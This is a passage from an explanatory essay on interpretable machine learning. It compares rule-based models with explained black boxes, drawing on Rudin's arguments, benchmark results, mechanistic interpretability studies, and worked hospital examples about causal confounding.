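Broader questions need more runs. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5% of its range ever changes the output by at least 1%. Suppose also that the output can't change faster than the input. If the output does change that much, it differs from its original value over at least a fifth of the allowed input changes, so 11 random tries have a more than 90% chance of detecting a difference. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the same question about ten features changing together takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, but the method has a guarantee that SHAP lacks.

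All this assumes that whoever produces the explanation is honest. People can make a harmful model's explanations look harmless, and *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) lists this weakness among the field's unresolved problems.

### Reasons that are logically sufficient

An explanation can be proved if it is limited to a weaker claim. The hospital's network predicts a chance of recovery below 50% for every severe patient, so "severe" is a sufficient reason for that prediction, as it would be for a decision tree.

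The proof can take far more computation for a network than for a tree. To show that "severe" is enough, a program has to check that no combination of the other features changes the prediction. With 30 other yes/no features, there are about a billion combinations. Logic solvers and tools for verifying neural networks can check many at once, but the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is even harder.

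The proof also depends on which patients the program treats as possible. In the fever example, the nurse's tick is a sufficient reason for the model's output. The doctor's tick isn't, because the program allows patients for whom the two ticks disagree. If the analyst adds the fact that the ticks always agree, the doctor's tick becomes a sufficient reason too, although the model ignores it. This is the same choice as the one between marginal and conditional Shapley values, and a formal proof doesn't show which option is right.

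### Regions that are necessary and sufficient

A sufficient reason doesn't say when the prediction would be different. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for a region $A$ of inputs and a region $B$ of outputs such that inputs in $A$ lead to outputs in $B$, and inputs outside $A$ don't. They score each pair of regions by

$$\text{score}(A,B) = P\big(f(X) \in B \mid X \in A\big)\times P\big(f(X) \notin B \mid X \notin A\big).$$

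If 90% of the inputs inside $A$ give outputs in $B$, and 80% of those outside $A$ give outputs outside $B$, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A score of 1 means the two regions match perfectly, at least for inputs like those in the data.

The score measures only an association between the region and the output, though Chen and colleagues describe it in causal terms. They imagine two interventions, one that draws an input from inside the region and one that draws it from outside. The comparison isn't causal because each intervention draws a complete row from the data, with all its usual correlations.

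The hospital's network illustrates the problem. Let $A$ be "no drug" and $B$ "a predicted chance of recovery of at least 50%". Of the 100 untreated patients, 80 are mild cases and have predictions in $B$. Of the 100 treated patients, 80 are severe cases and have predictions outside $B$. The score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, although changing the drug input never moves a prediction into or out of $B$. The score can be even higher when two features always agree. In the fever example, the region "the doctor's box is ticked" scores the maximum of 1, although the model doesn't use that box.

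The version that Chen and colleagues use for training and testing largely avoids this. It breaks the correlations by taking the region's own features from one patient and all other features from another patient, so the output can't depend on a feature that the model ignores. If a share $p$ of the patients have outputs in $B$, a region based only on ignored features scores $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. The score of the "no drug" region also drops to 0.25. The word "causal" fits this version as a description of the model, but it doesn't fit the definition in the paper.

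They tested the method on small neural networks trained on four datasets, against 17 other methods that learn rules or rate features.

| Dataset | Score | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Edible or poisonous mushrooms | 0.988 | 0.966 |
| Serious late payment of loans | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| Phishing websites | 0.950 | 0.893 |
| Good or bad credit risks | 0.750 | 0.720 |

The comparison favours the new method because, unlike the rule learners, it optimises the score directly. The researchers also had to convert the feature ratings into regions themselves. The new method's lead on the last dataset is within the variation between runs. On the mushroom data, several rivals scored between 0.25 and 0.27, which is about what a region with no influence on the output would get.

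The regions are also harder to read than rules because their boundaries are quadratic, with squares and products of features. A region based on five features has 21 coefficients, and a doctor can't check it the way they can check "IF severe AND drug". Box-shaped regions, which read like rules, scored lower. Learning a region for the phishing data took about 12 minutes, and checking a new case then took a fraction of a millisecond.

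One proposed use is to track how a model changes with further training. In a two-dimensional example, the measure of how much of the old region remained was 0.733 after conservative retraining, 0.573 after medium and 0.586 after aggressive. The measure distinguished conservative retraining from the other two, but it was slightly higher for aggressive than for medium retraining, the reverse of the expected order.

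A high score does not measure the drug's effect on patients. For the network trained without severity, let $B$ be "a predicted chance of recovery of at least 60%". The region "no drug" then scores 1 under both versions. Going without the drug is necessary and sufficient for $B$ in this network, but it lowers a patient's actual chance of recovery.

### Explaining the computation inside a network

All these methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also study what happens inside the network, since they can read and change every number there. Karimi describes this work, called mechanistic interpretability, as exact causal discovery on the network's own computation. He adds that nobody can follow billions of small steps, so researchers need causal abstraction, which groups the steps into a few variables that people understand.

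An abstraction can be tested. Suppose the claim is that one group of units in the hospital's network represents severity and nothing else. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a mild case, copies the activity of those units, and inserts it into the same units while the network processes the severe patient who takes the drug. If the claim is right, the prediction should change from 40% to 90%. Because the researcher sets the units directly, confounding among patients can't affect the result.

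Proving the abstraction would require testing every pair of inputs. The hospital's network has four possible inputs and so 16 pairs, but a network with 30 yes/no features has about $10^{18}$ pairs. For a large network, researchers usually test a sample, which gives evidence that the abstraction holds but doesn't prove it.

Explaining a model with higher-level features can also reintroduce confounding. Sani and colleagues point out that causal explanation methods usually assume that nothing hidden affects both a feature and the model's prediction. This assumption is reasonable for the network's inputs, such as pixels, but fails for higher-level features such as a smile.

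Karimi argues that explanation always requires the true causal model of whatever is being explained. He proves that knowing this model is enough to answer questions about the data, the predictor and individual decisions. This result is less surprising given that he defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the true model. It still helps to separate questions about the predictor from questions about the data, because researchers can experiment freely on a network but not on patients.

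## Choosing between a rule-based model and an explained black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She also co-wrote the papers on certified rule lists and causal falling rule lists. Her argument is about how a model works, which she distinguishes from how the world works. Even if she is right, a hospital still needs a causal argument before it acts on a model's rules.

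### Rudin's premises

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability must conflict. When the columns of a dataset have natural meanings, such as age or number of earlier arrests, she finds that neural networks and random forests often predict no better than a short rule list. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they found and corrected errors in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

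She also suggests why this might be common. When data are limited, many models usually perform almost equally well (the Rashomon set), and if the set is large enough, it probably includes a readable one. This is a conjecture about typical datasets, so a hospital still has to check whether it holds for its own data.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, this rule list had similar error rates:

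```
IF male AND aged 18-20                     THEN arrest
ELSE IF aged 21-23 AND 2-3 prior offences  THEN arrest
ELSE IF more than 3 prior offences         THEN arrest
ELSE                                            no arrest
```

Rudin next argues that explanations of a black box must be partly wrong. If an explanation matched the black box everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and nobody knows which. An explanation can also match the black box's predictions while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because it could be using age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

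This premise applies to surrogates, but not to every explanation. A proved sufficient reason can be completely faithful without replacing the model, because it describes only part of what the model does.

Explanations can also leave out too much. A heatmap of an image shows which parts a network uses, but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the heatmap for "transverse flute".

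Another of Rudin's premises is that a judge who knows something that isn't in the database can't tell how far to adjust a black box's score. COMPAS, for example, ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Her last premise is that complicated models invite clerical errors. If a form has 130 entries and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the form has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake.

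These two problems don't come only from black boxes. A decision tree with 130 inputs would suffer from the same typing errors. According to Rudin, COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published the formula, so the obstacle there is secrecy.

### Rules learned directly and rules fitted to a black box

Mahya and Fürnkranz (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations*, tested whether a surrogate describes a black box better than rules learned without it. They trained a random forest on each of four datasets. To build the surrogate, they used GLocalX to merge explanations of the forest's individual predictions into one set of rules. For comparison, they used JRip, an older rule learner, to learn rules directly from the data.

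| Dataset | Agreement with the forest: GLocalX | Agreement with the forest: JRip | Accuracy: GLocalX | Accuracy: JRip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 94.2% | 95.7% | 76.2% | 83.9% |
| Credit risk | 76.4% | 80.9% | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Mortality | 81.9% | 83.8% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| Reoffending | 80.4% | 83.6% | 75.6% | 78.2% |

JRip's rules agreed with the forest more often on all four, although JRip had no access to it. But the comparison favours JRip, which learned from 80% of the records, while the forest used 60% and GLocalX used the other 20%. JRip also produced more rules on the income data, 28 to GLocalX's 10.

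The forest was probably weak, too. GLocalX's predictions differed from the forest's on 5.8% of the income cases, so the forest's accuracy was at most 82.0%, below JRip's 83.9%. A more accurate black box might have been harder to match.

The two sets of rules for the income data agreed with the forest to a similar degree but were very different, so high fidelity doesn't show that either set contains the forest's reasons. In a second experiment, which used feature weights instead of rules, Mahya and Fürnkranz report that the directly learned model performed better on every dataset, but their results show that the post-hoc method was more accurate on one dataset and had higher fidelity on another.

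### How much accuracy readable models lose

Critics of Rudin's position doubt that readable models are accurate enough. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) accept that readable models sometimes match black boxes in accuracy, but say that using only readable models is "often a severe limitation". *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if nobody can read it.

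Recent comparisons on tabular data show that the loss depends on how short the model must be. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared several methods on 24 real datasets and counted the parts a reviewer would have to inspect.

| Model | Mean AUC | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.909 | 3,051 |
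| Explainable boosting machine | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| RuleFit | 0.900 | 133 |

The explainable boosting machine, an additive model like the one in the pneumonia study, lost almost no performance here. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) also studied additive models and found no strict trade-off on tabular data.

In *XNNTab* (2025), single trees scored below boosted trees on all seven datasets. The gap in macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight, was 0.015 on one dataset (0.735 against 0.750) and 0.19 on another (0.448 against 0.638).

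Even additive models do less well on larger benchmarks. These benchmarks rank methods by Elo, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means the stronger method should win on ten datasets for each one it loses (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). In *TabArena* (2025), the leading ensemble of neural networks scored 1,569 and an ensemble of explainable boosting machines scored 1,292, so the neural networks should win on about 83% of datasets. The best method on each dataset had on average 14.4% less error than the boosting machines and 6.4% less than the neural networks.

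The most accurate methods, tabular foundation models, have since moved further ahead. These are large networks trained in advance on many datasets. On 98 classification datasets in *TabAbax* (2026), the best of them scored 1,405, compared with 1,143 for tuned boosted trees and 949 for tuned linear models. The comparison included no single trees or rule lists. *TabTune* (2025) puts the foundation models' typical accuracy gain over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points.

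Wang and Johansson (2026) point out in *MotherTree* that these networks predict directly from the training records and leave no separate model to inspect. They trained a network that reads a dataset and outputs an ordinary decision tree of depth 5. On 64 tasks, its trees were competitive with other trees of that size, including some distilled from a foundation model. The training data came from artificial causal models, but the network learned only to predict labels, so its trees have no causal guarantee.

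A hospital that wants a readable model should try several kinds. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best at classification. Methods that search explicitly for small models took significantly longer to train.

The evidence supports Rudin's first premise for additive models compared with boosted trees, but not for short trees in general, and the best foundation models have made the premise harder to defend. These figures all measure forecast accuracy, whereas Watson's argument is about health outcomes, which depend on choosing the right treatment. A more accurate forecast doesn't guarantee the right choice. In the Californian welfare data, a two-level policy tree did as well as a causal forest, but on the simulated IHDP data, a depth-6 tree had four times the error of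 the model it was trained to imitate.

### Secret models and unreadable rules

Companies have a commercial reason to keep models secret, since few customers would pay for each use of a four-line rule list. Rudin proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then compare the two, and lawmakers would not have to define "equally accurate".

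Both proposals also require someone to decide which models count as readable. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask whether all models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev note in *No silver bullet* that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition. The RuleFit model, for example, has 133 parts, and its rules typically have three or four conditions each, so a reviewer may have to read several hundred conditions and then add up the weights. Some of this length may be avoidable. Rudin writes that greedy algorithms can use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy.

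### Whether people understand and decide better

The studies below test explanations of a model's decisions. They don't compare people who use a readable model with people who use an explained black box, so they provide only indirect evidence about which to choose.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment with 200 people who tried to predict a simulated AI's decisions about artificial time series. The explanations were correct 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the time. With less correct explanations, fewer people predicted well. But even with fully correct ones, only some did much better than chance, and some who predicted well gave the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. A rule-based model always gives correct information about itself, but this experiment suggests that correct information isn't enough for everyone to understand a model. (The explanations highlighted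 important features, so short rules might work better.)

Other studies tested whether explanations improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts with help from an AI. Some participants saw similar examples, some saw words highlighted by LIME, and some saw words highlighted at random. All three groups made better decisions than people who saw no explanations. Random highlights contain no information about the AI's reasons, so better decisions don't prove that people understood those reasons.

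Uninformative explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which people learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. Those who saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier did worse than those who saw no explanation. The task may explain why this result differs from the one for deceptive texts, since these people had to predict the classifier's decisions, whereas those readers had to judge the texts themselves.

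Rules may also make people more confident. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), average confidence in the high-accuracy condition was 4.07 after rule-based explanations and 3.61 after feature-importance ones. This is an advantage only if the rules are right, because confidence in a confounded rule could lead a doctor to withhold a drug that works.

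### Different purposes

*Position* (2026) reports a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners, of whom nine used only readable models and nine others combined them with post-hoc explanations. Using both can make sense because people want explanations for different purposes. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) likewise judge an interpretation partly by its relevance to a particular audience.

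**Deciding whom to treat.** The hospital needs a policy that improves patients' outcomes, so it should compare the readable policy with the black-box one by their estimated outcomes. Fidelity to the black box doesn't matter if the readable policy will replace it.

An auditor of a system in use has to describe the model that makes the decisions. A new rule list trained on the same records may be more accurate, but it can't show what the existing system does. The auditor can use a surrogate to find suspicious patterns and then check them by running the system on edited records.

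An unreliable explanation can still help a developer debug a model, because the developer can test each suspicion it raises. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. She accepts that either a readable model or an explained black box would have revealed this.

**Giving a reason to the person affected.** *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that people need the reasons for a decision to challenge it, and that disclosing information isn't enough. A path through a decision tree, with redundant conditions removed, gives such a reason, as does a proved sufficient reason for a black box. "You would have got the loan with \$1,000 less debt" is also true of the model if someone has checked it by running the model on the edited record. But a person who pays off debt may also use up savings, and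 the model may then refuse the loan again.

### Images and language

If-then rules work poorly on raw images and text, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Researchers have tried several ways to make neural networks for these tasks more readable.

Rudin describes networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, such a network may match the bird's head and throat to stored examples and add up the weighted similarities. The matches are part of the computation, so they can't be a false account of it. The accuracy was close to that of the original networks. A person still has to guess which features make the network score two throats as similar.

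Another approach uses named intermediate concepts. For example, one part of a model predicts concepts such as "enlarged heart" and "fluid in the lungs" from a chest X-ray, and another part predicts the diagnosis from those concepts alone. A doctor can correct a wrong concept and rerun the second part. However, a concept's name doesn't guarantee what its score measures. The score for "fluid in the lungs" may also contain other information from the image, such as the type of X-ray machine.

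In a causally structured version, the concepts also influence one another, so changing "heart failure" would change "fluid in the lungs" before the model makes its prediction. Without that structure, the criterion of Hwang and colleagues allows a what-if question about heart failure only if the model leaves out the concepts that heart failure affects. The causal structure lets the model answer more such questions, but the answers depend on the assumed causal relations and describe the model's predictions, not what a treatment would do.

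Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make the network itself simple enough to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall performance.

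One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a piece of text should close with a single or a double quotation mark. It detects the opening mark, records its type, and copies that type to the end. The models could still do the tasks when the researchers fixed everything outside the circuits at average values, but performance dropped sharply when they removed only the circuits.

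They could also predict new failures. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal, and the full model did fail on such lists.

These are causal experiments on the network, but they cover selected tasks and don't prove that the description holds for every input. Gao and colleagues say that fixing parts at their averages is an imperfect test. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect such models to become as capable as the best systems. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

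*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that combine neural networks with formal logic. Some build a requirement into the network, while others check the output afterwards. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proposes steps in a mathematical proof, and the proof checker Lean verifies them, although AlphaProof can't explain why it chose a particular step. A similar check can guarantee that a treatment plan never exceeds a maximum dose, but finding out whether the dose helps patients still requires a trial or a defensible analysis of records.

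### Three hospitals

Suppose the first hospital has a randomised trial of 2,000 patients. It uses half of them to learn two policies, a two-level tree and a black-box forest, and tests both on the other 1,000. The policies give the same advice for 850 of these, so the comparison depends on the remaining 150. The trial randomly gave 75 of them the treatment that the forest recommends, and 48 recovered (64%). The other 75 got the treatment that the tree recommends, and 42 recovered (56%).

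The forest's advantage is 8 points among these patients, or 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 points overall, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to +3.5. Choosing the tree might therefore mean 12 fewer recoveries per 1,000 patients, but the true figure could be anywhere from 11 more to 35 fewer. The hospital can reasonably start with the tree, which its doctors can check, and randomise further patients for whom the policies disagree. If the forest's advantage turns out to be real, Watson's argument is a reason to choose the forest.

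The second hospital has only records. Suppose it has 20,000 of them, which include severity and have the same proportions as the original 200-patient example. The drug appears to add 10 points to the recovery rate for both mild and severe cases, and sampling error is small with this many records. A neural network would add nothing, because a four-leaf tree already contains all the recovery rates.

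The main concern now is hidden confounding. The hospital leaves out each recorded variable in turn and finds that the most informative one shifts the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5. A hidden factor that strong could erase the effect for severe cases, which takes a factor of 4/3, but not for mild cases, which takes a factor of 2. So if the doctors consider a stronger hidden factor implausible, the hospital can recommend the drug for mild cases, but it should run a trial for severe ones. Before doing either, it should show the tree to the doctors, who may know of a confounder missing from the records, such as frailty.

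The third hospital has bought a secret model that recommends which pneumonia patients to admit. The hospital should first get permission to run the model on edited records. It can then remove asthma from the records of asthmatic patients and check whether their predicted risk rises. If it does, the model treats asthma as protective, and the doctors need to ask whether asthmatics do well only because they usually get intensive care.

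The hospital also tests whether the model uses race. It changes only the recorded race of 300 randomly chosen patients and finds that no recommendation changes. If changing race altered the recommendation for more than 1% of such patients, a sample of 300 would include at least one case about 95% of the time. The test only detects direct use of race, so the model could still use postcode as a substitute.

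If the seller refuses such tests, the hospital has only the model's past recommendations. It could fit a surrogate to them, but might repeat ProPublica's mistake of blaming the model for using a feature that is merely correlated with the ones it uses. The hospital can still compare past predictions with patients' outcomes, and train a readable model on its own records to see whether it predicts as well. Neither check shows who benefits from admission. For that, the hospital needs the same kind of evidence as the other two.
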